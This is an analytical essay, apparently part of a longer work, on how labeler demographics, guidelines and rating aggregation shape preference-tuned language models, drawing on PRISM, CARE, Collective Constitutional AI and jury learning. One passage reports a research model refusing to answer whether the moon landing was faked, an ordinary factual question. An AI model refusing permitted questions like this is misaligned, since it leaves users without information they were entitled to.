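Instructions can change a model without any change in its labelers, as InstructGPT's hedging suggested. The evidence for the researchers' influence is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI's researchers could influence the model in several ways, including writing the instructions and screening the labelers. A leaning toward the views of educated, well-paid liberals also fits what one might guess about the staff of a San Francisco technology company, perhaps better than it fits contractors in Bangladesh. But the InstructGPT paper doesn't include a survey of the researchers, so readers can't compare their views with the model's, as Santurkar and colleagues did for labelers.

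### The case of "delve"

The best-known attempt to trace a model's habit to its labelers concerns ChatGPT's notorious overuse of "delve", which soon spread to people's writing. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. That year, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that the habit came from African workers who gave feedback on models, because the word is more common in Nigerian English.

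One weakness of this theory is that nobody has published records of who ranked ChatGPT's answers. The Kenyan workers TIME described labeled toxic text for a filter. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for the supposed difference in dialect by checking 21 words that ChatGPT overuses against the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different varieties of the language. They found no sign that any variety used these words especially often.

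That is only weak evidence against the theory, because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. In PubMed's 2020 abstracts, all forms of "delve" appeared about once per million words. If that were the average rate, a million-word sample from a variety that used the word at an average rate would still contain three or more examples about 8% of the time. So even if Nigerians used "delve" three times as often as other people, a corpus of this size could easily fail to show it.

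Juzek and Ward also recruited 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the overused words and one without. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants preferred the other abstract about 58% of the time. They showed no clear preference in the remaining pairs. The researchers suspected that some participants already associated "delve" with AI, which makes it hard to tell from such a test what labelers would have thought a few years earlier.

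Juzek and Ward (2025) tried again with a better design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first had a Llama model continue about 10,000 abstracts, before and after tuning. The tuned version used "underscore" 29 times as often. They then had the model write many abstracts from the same keywords and selected 30 pairs of similar length. In each pair, one abstract had many of the words that had become more common and the other had few. They removed any abstract containing any of the 21 most notorious words, so the experiment didn't test "delve" itself.

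Juzek and Ward recruited their evaluators in Global South countries where many people use English, such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. Of the 400 recruits, 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. Nearly half of the possible ratings were lost, mostly because people failed attention checks or answered too fast to have read the text. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, evaluators preferred the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

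This supports human feedback as a cause, though less firmly than the published statistics suggest. The main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all the ratings as independent, even though they come from only 30 pairs of abstracts and each person rated up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. Its p-value, below 0.001, comes from testing whether the share differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. A result at least that far from 50% would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

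If the preference is real, it could become obvious in the finished model even if it is too slight for any one labeler to notice. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. The exact solution would multiply the odds of the wordier style by 2.6 with a β of 0.1, and by about 120 with a β of 0.02.

Even then, the experiment doesn't show that the evaluators' nationality affected the result, because nobody from Britain or the United States rated the same abstracts. Juzek and Ward suggest other explanations. Labelers tend to be young and may prefer words that are gaining popularity, as most of the overused words were before ChatGPT. Or labelers without time to judge the content may treat impressive words as a sign of quality. The researchers removed the fastest ratings, which may have weakened this last effect in their data.

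A follow-up could recruit Nigerian and British evaluators of similar ages, give them the same pairs, and have half of each group work under time pressure. Dialect would be a more likely cause if only the Nigerians preferred the words, and the task would be more likely if everyone in a hurry preferred them. The study would need a large sample, because even with 4,000 usable ratings per nationality, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of at least 1.1 points, and the effect in the original experiment was only 2.4 points above an even split.

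### Comparisons to make before blaming a pool

The first step is to ask the same questions of the base model, the model trained only on demonstrations and the finished chat model. Ryan and colleagues couldn't do this fully for Llama 2 because Meta hadn't released the version trained only on demonstrations. The questions should come from polls in both the labelers' countries and the countries people suspect of influencing the model.

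It also helps to know how much irrelevant details in the prompt change a model's answers. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, had models rate texts from the point of view of someone of a given age, race and gender. For comparison, they used "placebo" descriptions, such as the person's house number or zodiac sign. If a house number changes a model's answers as much as a nationality does, the apparent cultural leaning may be noise.

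After that, a developer can change one possible source at a time and keep the others the same.

| Possible source | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model | Models trained on the same labels lean in different directions |
| Prompts | The subjects and languages that labelers see | The leaning changes mainly on the subjects added |
| Instructions | The guidelines, with the same labelers | The same people's rankings change, and so does the model |
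| Researchers | The team that writes the guidelines, screens applicants and settles hard cases | Two teams hiring from the same applicants produce different models |
| Labelers | The people who rank the answers | The models differ more than models trained on random splits of the same people |

Polling the base model is the easiest of these checks because it requires no training. If the leaning is already as strong in the base model as in the finished one, the labelers probably didn't cause it. They may still be able to correct it if the developer gives them prompts on the subjects where it appears.

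## Recruiting a broader pool and measuring what changes

A developer that thinks its labelers are too alike can recruit more widely, and several large projects have tried. A wider pool can change the data, a research model trained on that data, or a released product. These effects are easy to confuse, but a project can produce a far more varied dataset without changing the answer any user gets.

### Choosing a population

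For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Most then held about six conversations each with chatbots, for a total of 8,011. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or roughly £16,000 in total.

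The 1,396 people who held conversations shared the work very evenly. They averaged 5.7 conversations each, with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an effective number of about 1,350 labelers. Anthropic's red team of about 300 people had an effective number of at most 77.

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, the dataset's best-known figure, and lived in 38. Prolific could match samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity only in the United States and the United Kingdom, where the researchers aimed for at least 300 people each. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies with quotas, so that Prolific's many European users wouldn't dominate the sample. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. Those from Africa, for example, are much more representative of the continent's English-speaking Prolific users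 than of its population as a whole.

Kirk and colleagues used the national samples to test how much it matters who chooses a model. They repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the US sample, used each group's average ratings to pick a favorite model, and calculated how well that model suited the whole sample. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that other people rated poorly. Groups of 100 men also tended to make worse choices for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100.

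Groups of 100 white people chose favorites that suited the whole sample better than representative groups' favorites did, but suited people who weren't white less well. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have concluded that the all-white pool was better.

This probably exaggerates the advantage of large groups, because the satisfaction measure included the people who chose the model, and a group of 100 is about a third of a sample of about 300. No group could have chosen a model that suited everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

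Rankings of the 21 models also varied by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama 2 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But rankings from random samples of 100 people were also noisy, with little separating the top ten models, so these shifts are weak evidence that preferences differ by region.

A much larger survey suggests that recruiting from more countries may add less variety than recruiters expect. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the country's adults on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched on race.

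Participants chose between answers that reflected different values. One set of answers contrasted tradition and religion with secular reasoning. Another contrasted economic and physical security ("survival values") with individual self-expression. These are the two main dimensions on which people differ in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. On the everyday requests tested, the two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries, but people within each country differed a great deal.

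For questions like these, a developer with an all-American pool might therefore gain more by including both devout and secular Americans than by adding an equal number of secular Brazilians. That may not hold for questions about local customs. The researchers wrote the requests in English, had them translated, and left out a few that didn't suit other cultures.

### Languages, and who judges in them

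PRISM's English requirement excludes many people whose views a global pool is meant to include. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, partly fixes this, since about 66% of its comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. People who speak only Bengali or Swahili still couldn't have taken part.

The language labelers work in can also change the answers they judge. Zhang and colleagues found that models answering in English leaned strongly toward secular and self-expressive values. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values. An Indian labeler working in Hindi may therefore see a different range of answers to the same question than a colleague working in English.

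Aya, a project by the AI company Cohere, covers far more languages. Native speakers wrote questions and answers in 65 of them, so they are authors rather than labelers. A related Aya dataset contains harmful prompts in eight languages, some harmful everywhere and others only in a particular culture. Cohere has also released models under the Aya name.

People writing in their native language don't always write about their culture. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) went through Aya by hand and removed general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has. They kept 27% of the Chinese examples, 18% of the Japanese and only 3% of the Arabic. Sahu and colleagues' much higher figure, 68%, came from a language model's broad tags and covered many more languages. A question about boiling rice might count as cultural under Sahu's method but not under Guo's, so anyone quoting either percentage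 should say what it counts.

Aya doesn't have native speakers' judgments of answers about culture, so Guo and colleagues collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, had nine models answer them in the matching language, and asked native speakers to rate each answer from 1 to 10. They then tuned four small models with DPO on the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question. The table shows average scores, also out of 10, on 150 new questions about each culture.

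| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arabic, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49, 6.89 | 5.33, 5.84 | 5.09, 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78, 4.88 | 3.30, 3.86 | 2.63, 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28, 7.61 | 4.61, 5.06 | 3.78, 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53, 3.61 | 2.11, 2.38 | 2.34, 2.35 |

All 12 averages rose, by a mean of 0.38 points. If the change on a single question typically varied by 2 points, an average over 150 questions would have a standard error of 0.16, so the smallest gains could be chance. Guo and colleagues concluded that models with more cultural knowledge at the start benefited more. Mistral fits that conclusion because it started low and barely improved, but Llama also started low and made the largest gain in the table.

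These changes reached research models, which is further than the PRISM or Aya datasets went. But only two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers supplied the main ratings. Nine other people each rated a sample of 75 questions, and their scores closely matched the originals, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92, much higher than the 0.3 to 0.4 typical of toxicity ratings. Native speakers may simply agree about whether an answer describes a festival correctly, in which case two careful raters could be enough for that task, though far too few to represent Arab opinion on marriage.

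It's also unclear how much of the gain came from having native labelers. CARE's data improved models more than general preference data did, with only a third to a seventeenth as many examples, but the two kinds of data differed in subject as well as in who judged them. Adding questions about foreign cultures also raised scores on questions about the local culture, from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic, for example, so some of what the models learned may not have been specific to any culture. A useful control would be to have informed outsiders, such as people who had studied Arabic abroad, rate the same answers to the same questions, and then train another model on their ratings.

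A reward model can fail to reflect even good native judgments. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, for ten cultures. The best model was right 76.5% of the time. Questions about values were the hardest, and most of the models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on whether the answer suited it.

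The test also helped predict how chat models would perform after tuning. When the researchers tuned a chat model with each of 17 reward models, the reward models' scores on the test explained more than 60% of the variation in the chat models' cultural performance. Scores on a general test translated from English explained less than 10%. A developer who has paid for Arabic comparisons would benefit from running a test like this before starting reinforcement learning.

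### Letting participants pick the subject

PRISM's researchers asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about something connected with their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Participants chose the specific topics, and the researchers gave them no guidelines on what made an answer good.

Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics by text similarity to see whether different people raised different subjects. About 30% of the messages fit none of the topics. The instructions strongly affected what people raised. When they could ask about anything, they tended toward recipes, travel and popular culture. When asked for a controversial topic, they raised abortion, gender and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians.

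Background also mattered, but less. After adjusting for the type of conversation, 11% of the links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and nonbinary people discussed gender more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Messages from people of different backgrounds also overlapped a lot. 84% of small clusters of very similar messages were at least as demographically mixed as random selection would have made them. For example, seven religious and seven nonreligious people asked in nearly the same words whether God exists.

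That overlap matters because people who choose their own topics are hard to compare. If Kenyans rate a model poorly, they may dislike its manner, or they may have asked about subjects it handles badly. Community Alignment mixes fixed and free prompts. The researchers supplied some opening prompts, and at least 10 people judged responses to each of 2,582 of them. The labelers wrote every later prompt themselves. A developer can compare groups on the shared prompts and use the others to find subjects it hadn't thought of.

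People may also not think to ask about what they take for granted. Someone who has never left Japan might not realize a habit needs explaining. For CARE, Guo and colleagues had international students search social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad". The students used what they found to write 646 questions about social norms and everyday knowledge, which earlier datasets had mostly missed. The method may work less well for customs that don't surprise students, such as those of older or poorer people.

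### Twenty-one models with much the same answer

Labelers can only choose among answers that models wrote, so even if the group is varied, their choices may not show how their preferences differ. Zhang and colleagues at Meta give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, but the available answers may all be secular.

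To measure how common this problem is, the researchers compared the 15,000 people in their survey with 21 leading models. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or with talking to one's mother. For each request, they chose among three answers that the researchers had selected to reflect different values and one ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The models then answered the same requests freely, and GPT-4o classified their answers. On the answers shown in the survey, GPT-4o's classifications matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time.

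People's choices centered on balanced answers but varied widely in every direction. Almost all of the models' answers in English were secular and self-expressive, while only 41% of the people fell in that group. More random word sampling didn't reliably produce answers with more varied values.

Some of the spread among people is probably noise. About 70% of the requests concerned these two dimensions, so if the split was even, each person's score on a dimension came from about seven choices, compared with about 21 answers for a model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of a person who picked at random among the three selected answers would vary by about 0.15, while the score of a model answering at random would vary by only 0.09. The main analysis also left out every case where someone preferred Llama's ordinary answer, which may have removed some of the choices closest to what models write.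 Neither problem explains why all 21 models leaned the same way while people's scores centered on the middle.

Developers usually generate each candidate answer separately. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues prompted one model to write four answers at once and have them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling because once one kind of answer appears, another of the same kind is less likely.

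| Share of requests with at least one answer of this kind among four | Answers written separately | Answers written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 15% | 60% |
| Survival values | 30% | 53% |

The instruction doesn't mention tradition or survival, so the model could already write such answers but rarely did. The labelers in Community Alignment chose among three answers produced with this instruction and one ordinary Llama answer in the first turn of each conversation.

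The researchers also tested whether the change helps a model learn a labeler's preferences. They took PRISM's opening prompts and had GPT-4o act as a labeler that always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as the more traditional one. They trained two Llama models on these choices. Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, hardly made the Llama models more traditional. When the training data instead used varied answers from a single model, the tuned models reflected the chosen value better than the original models about 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the method and the value.

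GPT-4o both labeled the data and judged the results. Real labelers would be less consistent, so the gains in practice might well be smaller. Still, the experiment shows a serious weakness in simply recruiting more people. PRISM's participants could have held strong traditional values without giving a model much chance to learn them.

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, a different group from the 15,000 survey respondents. A labeling platform supplied them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. A subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. The median labeler made 67 comparisons and the average was 65, so a few very busy people can't have dominated the data as they did in many earlier pools. The dataset changes the data available for training. The Llama experiments changed research models, but they used GPT-4o's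 judgments instead of the new labelers'.

### A thousand Americans write principles for a model

Recruiting more labelers does little if a short document written by employees guides the training, so Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried asking the public to write the document. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which their survey company couldn't track.

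The researchers also excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because pilot participants without that knowledge had given poor data. They assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, citing a March 2023 poll in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But that leaves as many as four in ten who might have failed a strict version of this screening, so the sample is better described as representing Americans who already followed AI a little.

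Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and ones they couldn't implement through training, which left 275.

Next, the researchers looked for statements with support across different kinds of voters. An algorithm divided voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. If everyone in the larger group but only 60% of the smaller one agreed, the statement would score 0.60, below the cutoff of 0.723, even though about 86% of all voters agreed. The researchers had set the cutoff to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time.

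About half of the public's ideas also appeared in the company's document. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, showing all sides of an issue, and accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles were also more likely than the company's to describe good behavior rather than behavior to avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the company's model had an Elo score of 22 and the public's had 0, which means the company's would win about 53% of the time, a barely detectable difference. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with an especially large improvement on disability.

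Some answers differed more noticeably. Asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's version explained the evidence that it was real, while the company's version refused to answer. Asked whether to legalize murder, the public's version argued against it, while the company's declined to discuss such acts.

On the same polling questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, the public's version surprisingly matched the opinions of every US political group less well than the company's version did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public's version declining more often to give an opinion. Americans had asked for an impartial model, and a model that declines to answer a political question doesn't resemble the people who do answer it. A developer who used opinion polls to check whether public input had worked might have concluded that it had failed.

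The experiment shows that changing the constitution changed the model, but it is less clear that the public's values caused the change. The researchers removed repeated ideas from the public's list, whereas the company's list used the word "harmless" six times. They also trained only one model on each document. A third model, trained on the company's ideas after the same editing and in similarly positive language, would help separate the effect of the public's values from that of the researchers' editing and wording.

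*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the public model's performance as a sign that alignment could become more democratic. That performance does remove one practical objection, since the public's rules didn't make the model noticeably less capable. It is weaker evidence about who would hold power, because Anthropic was free to ignore the result.

The experiment changed a research model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the product's constitution. The company has since replaced that constitution's list of principles with a much longer document, published in January 2026.

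### What OpenAI changed after asking the public

OpenAI collected people's reactions to answers and derived rules from them. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credited earlier pilots with around 1,000 people with informing some changes. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a fuller exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. All of them could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

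Participants ranked four answers to each prompt. OpenAI had generated three of them to cover a range of realistic opinions, much as Community Alignment did, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the rules in the Model Spec.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This is high, considering that InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, though on different material. But it may not mean that people agreed with the Spec. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. OpenAI could have measured that influence by having the model rank the answers again without the rules. If agreement stayed close to 80%, the rules would explain little of it.

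The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and in the other, a model proposed changes and tested which ones brought its rankings closer to the public's. The automated method can handle many more people, but it missed some subtleties, such as participants' concern about a user who hinted at suicide.

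OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which changes to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the accepted changes included new guidance on generating political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists two proposals that OpenAI didn't adopt, one to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and one to allow erotica. The reviewers had considered risks that individual rankings couldn't reveal, including large-scale political manipulation. This concern is fair, because someone who likes one persuasive message hasn't necessarily thought about a campaign sending a different version to every voter.

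Of these projects, OpenAI's came closest to changing an entire released product, because it fed directly into the rules for the company's current models. But changing a rule doesn't guarantee different answers. To show that ChatGPT's behavior had changed, OpenAI would need to compare its answers to the same political questions before and after the update, then ask the original participants which they preferred. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

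Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods might produce different rules even from the same people. PRISM's participants said in the survey which qualities they considered important, and later rated how much those qualities had influenced their choice of a model. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related. Kirk and colleagues caution that the topics, the models or the design of the task might explain this. Still, someone who votes for "the AI should be neutral" on Polis may prefer an answer that takes their side when shown alternatives.

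### Who sets the questions

Recruiting a more varied group of people may do no more than improve the reputation of a company's decisions if the company still chooses the questions, the possible answers and what to do with the results. Ziems and colleagues distinguish designing with people at every stage from consulting them during one small part of the process. The table below applies this distinction to the main projects.

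| Project | What participants decided | What organizers decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Their topics, messages and ratings | The 21 models, a 50-word limit on answers, and the three types of conversation | Data |
| Community Alignment | Later messages and preferred answers | Some opening prompts and how to vary the answers | Data |
| CARE | Some of the questions, and the ratings | The five categories of cultural question and the nine models | Data and research models |
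| Collective Constitutional AI | Most of the statements, and the votes | Starting examples, which statements to remove, the cutoff and the final wording | A research model, then one principle in a product |
| OpenAI's public input | Rankings, reasons and their own criteria | Prompts, answers and which proposals to adopt | Rules for released models |

Huang and colleagues gave participants 21 example statements to start from, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles. They argue that these made little difference because only the earliest voters were likely to have seen them alongside so few other statements. Their choice of which statements to remove may have mattered more. For instance, they removed a participant's statement that AI should report illegal activity because a constitution couldn't make the model do that, though the statement was still a real opinion about how companies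 should build AI. The researchers acknowledge that their decisions could have affected how well the constitution represented the public, and they published the data and code so that others can choose differently.

Before the YouGov survey, Zhang and colleagues at Meta asked about 200 people in each country to judge a smaller set of answers. Participants who disliked all of them could describe a better one, and everyone wrote their own ideal answers to four more prompts. The responses supported the two value dimensions the researchers later emphasized. The researchers admit they could have missed values that neither they nor the participants thought to mention.

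OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback and that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants. It also recognizes that a process with many automated steps may not seem legitimate to people who can't easily follow it. A better questionnaire wouldn't fix the problem Kirk and colleagues raise, which is that participation "remains thin" when the people whose feedback improves a model don't share in the profits.

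An organizer can cheaply measure some of the effect of its own choices by randomly assigning half of the participants to judge its prompts and answers, and the other half to write their own prompts and describe the answers they want. If both halves produce similar rules, the organizer's choices probably mattered little. If participants repeatedly write prompts about a topic missing from the organizer's set, such as whether the chatbot should report crimes or who profits from it, the organizer learns that it should have asked about that topic.

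## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

A developer can recruit labelers from every group it serves, show them varied answers, and still produce a model that suits only one of those groups. Training usually reduces everyone's judgments to a single score for each answer, which can't show that two groups want different things.

### How pool shares determine the winner

In an invented example, 60% of group 1 prefers answer A to answer B, but only 5% of group 2 does. If group 1 supplies 70% of the comparisons and group 2 supplies 30%, A wins 43.5% of them (0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.05), so the reward model gives B the higher score. In a 90/10 pool, A wins 54.5% and the result flips. If s is group 1's share of the work, the two answers tie when:

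0.60s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.5, which gives s = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%

In the 70/30 pool, B wins even though group 1 is the majority and leans toward A, because group 1 is divided and group 2 is nearly unanimous. That may well be the right result, since 56.5% of the pool prefers B. But once group 1's share passes 82%, the model favors A, even though 95% of group 2 prefers B.

Reinforcement learning then widens the difference, even though nobody's opinion changes between the two pools. With even starting odds and a β of 0.1, the chat model under the exact solution would choose A 7% of the time after training on the 70/30 pool and 86% of the time after training on the 90/10 pool.

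Some developers collect several labels for each item and keep only the majority's choice. If they draw three labelers at random from the 70/30 pool, A wins the vote about 40% of the time, compared with 43.5% for a single labeler. With 101 labelers, A wins about 9% of the time. If the developer records only the winner, adding labelers therefore makes the data reflect the minority's views less. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that majority labels made models overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. The same may be true of reward models, but the study covered only one dataset and one family of models.

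*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a reward model reflects the preferences of a minority of labelers. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of labelers with different tastes, and varied the size of each group. The last column of the table below is calculated from their results.

| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy on majority's choices | Accuracy on minority's choices | Accuracy on a test set with the same mix as training |
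|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip would. But a developer who tested it on new judgments from the same pool would have seen about 69% accuracy, the same as when the groups were equal in size. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal the problem.

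### Keeping, averaging or discarding conflicting ratings

Ali and colleagues also tested five ways of handling disagreement, using the same participants as in their group comparisons. They tuned the same seven models on each version of the toxicity ratings and scored them on the same scale from 0 to 1. The numbers of examples below are estimates based on the paper's totals of 5,475 ratings and 1,761 items, with some disagreement on about 85% of items.

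| Ratings used for training | Approximate examples | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| The average for each item, rounded | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each item | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only items on which everyone agreed | 260 | 0.039 |

The unanimous items could have produced a poor result because there were only about a seventh as many of them as in the majority-vote version. They may also have been less useful, since people probably agree most often about blatant insults and plainly harmless replies, and a model can learn little from these about borderline cases.

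Averaging and majority voting make a fairer comparison because both produce one rating for each item. Averaging lowered toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, and the number of examples can't explain that difference. But this form of majority voting was unusually weak. When three people choose among five ratings, often no two of them agree. This would happen 48% of the time if people used all five ratings equally often. The real ratings were less evenly spread, but whenever all three people disagreed, the "majority" was one person's rating chosen at random. That may be why majority voting barely beat using one person's rating.

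Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains information worth keeping. However, averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping every rating, with about a third as many examples, even though an average hides disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 average to 3, and so do three ratings of 3. A simpler explanation is that using everyone's rating helps because individual errors partly cancel out, whether or not the model can learn that people disagreed.

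Two more training runs would help separate these explanations. One would use 260 randomly chosen items, to match the size of the unanimous version. The other would use every rating of about 570 items, to match the 1,761 examples in the middle three versions. Even then, the experiment would measure how well a model learned to avoid toxicity, not how well it served the outvoted participants. A model that reflected the views of those who found the answers inoffensive might have scored worse.

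A coarser rating scale can also lose information. When the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and dropped neutral ones, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. Some of that difference could again be due to having fewer ratings.

### Four alternatives in the same example

Suppose the developer with the 90/10 pool has users who are 70% group 1 and 30% group 2. The table shows how many users would get the answer they prefer under different methods, assuming the groups' preferences stay the same and training works perfectly.

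| Method | Answer given | Group 1 | Group 2 | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score from the pool | Always A | 60% | 5% | 43.5% |
| Reweighting to match the users | Always B | 40% | 95% | 56.5% |
| A jury with equal seats for each group | Always B | 40% | 95% | 56.5% |
| Protecting the worst-off group | A half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Conditioning on the user's group | A for group 1, B for group 2 | 60% | 95% | 70.5% |

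No method is best for everyone. Reweighting helps group 2 but hurts group 1, and protecting the worst-off group satisfies fewer people overall than reweighting does. Conditioning does best in this table, but it requires the developer to know each user's group, and it still leaves 40% of group 1 dissatisfied.

### Reweighting to a target population

Polling companies routinely correct for having interviewed too many people of one kind. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied the same correction to labels:

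weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

In the researchers' example, each post has six labels from one type of person and three from another, but each type makes up half the population. To correct for this, the first type's labels get a weight of 0.75 and the second type's get 1.5. The second type's labels should therefore count twice as much as the first's, so the researchers duplicated each of the second type's labels.

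They tested this on 3,000 tweets with simulated differences between the two types. A model trained on the unbalanced labels misestimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive, and copying the labels largely fixed this. Accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem and the improvement. The correction didn't help with hate speech, a much rarer label, across the full set of tweets, though it showed some promise on ambiguous ones.

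Reweighting takes little effort, but giving a label more weight adds no new opinion. In a pool of 100 equally active labelers split 90/10 between two groups, matching a 70/30 population gives each of the ten people in group 2 a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of about 0.78. The effective number of labelers drops from 100 to about 69, and any quirks among those ten people count for more. If a pool has no Bangladeshis, reweighting can't add their views. The developer also needs to know each labeler's traits and decide which population to match. Even after reweighting, the model still gives everyone the same answer.

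### Modeling each labeler and choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed collecting the labels first and deciding afterward whose judgments count. They trained a model to predict how each of 17,280 people would rate the toxicity of a comment they had never seen. The model used the comment's text, the person's demographic groups and what it had learned from that person's other ratings. Someone running an online forum can then specify the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

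On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made one prediction for everybody. A version that used people's demographic groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, which fits other evidence that demographics reveal fairly little about one person's ratings. The improvement over the standard model was especially large for Black participants, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 with individual predictions.

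The researchers then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The share of nonwhite members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share among the original labelers. Using these juries instead of the standard model changed about 14% of verdicts, mostly on comments that people had disagreed about more.

A jury makes the weights visible and easy to change. A forum could give women more seats for comments about women, and the system can also find the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict. In the invented example, a 12-person jury would favor B until group 1 had ten seats. But the jury still reaches a single verdict. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that even alignment methods designed for diversity can reduce several acceptable answers to one.

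The method also needs sensitive information about labelers, such as their race or sexual orientation, and enough people in each group to fill the jury's seats. Gordon and colleagues' test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men. The researchers also warn that someone could choose racist jurors, or that a platform could blame a jury for an unpopular decision. The platform should remain responsible for the decision because it chooses the jury's makeup.

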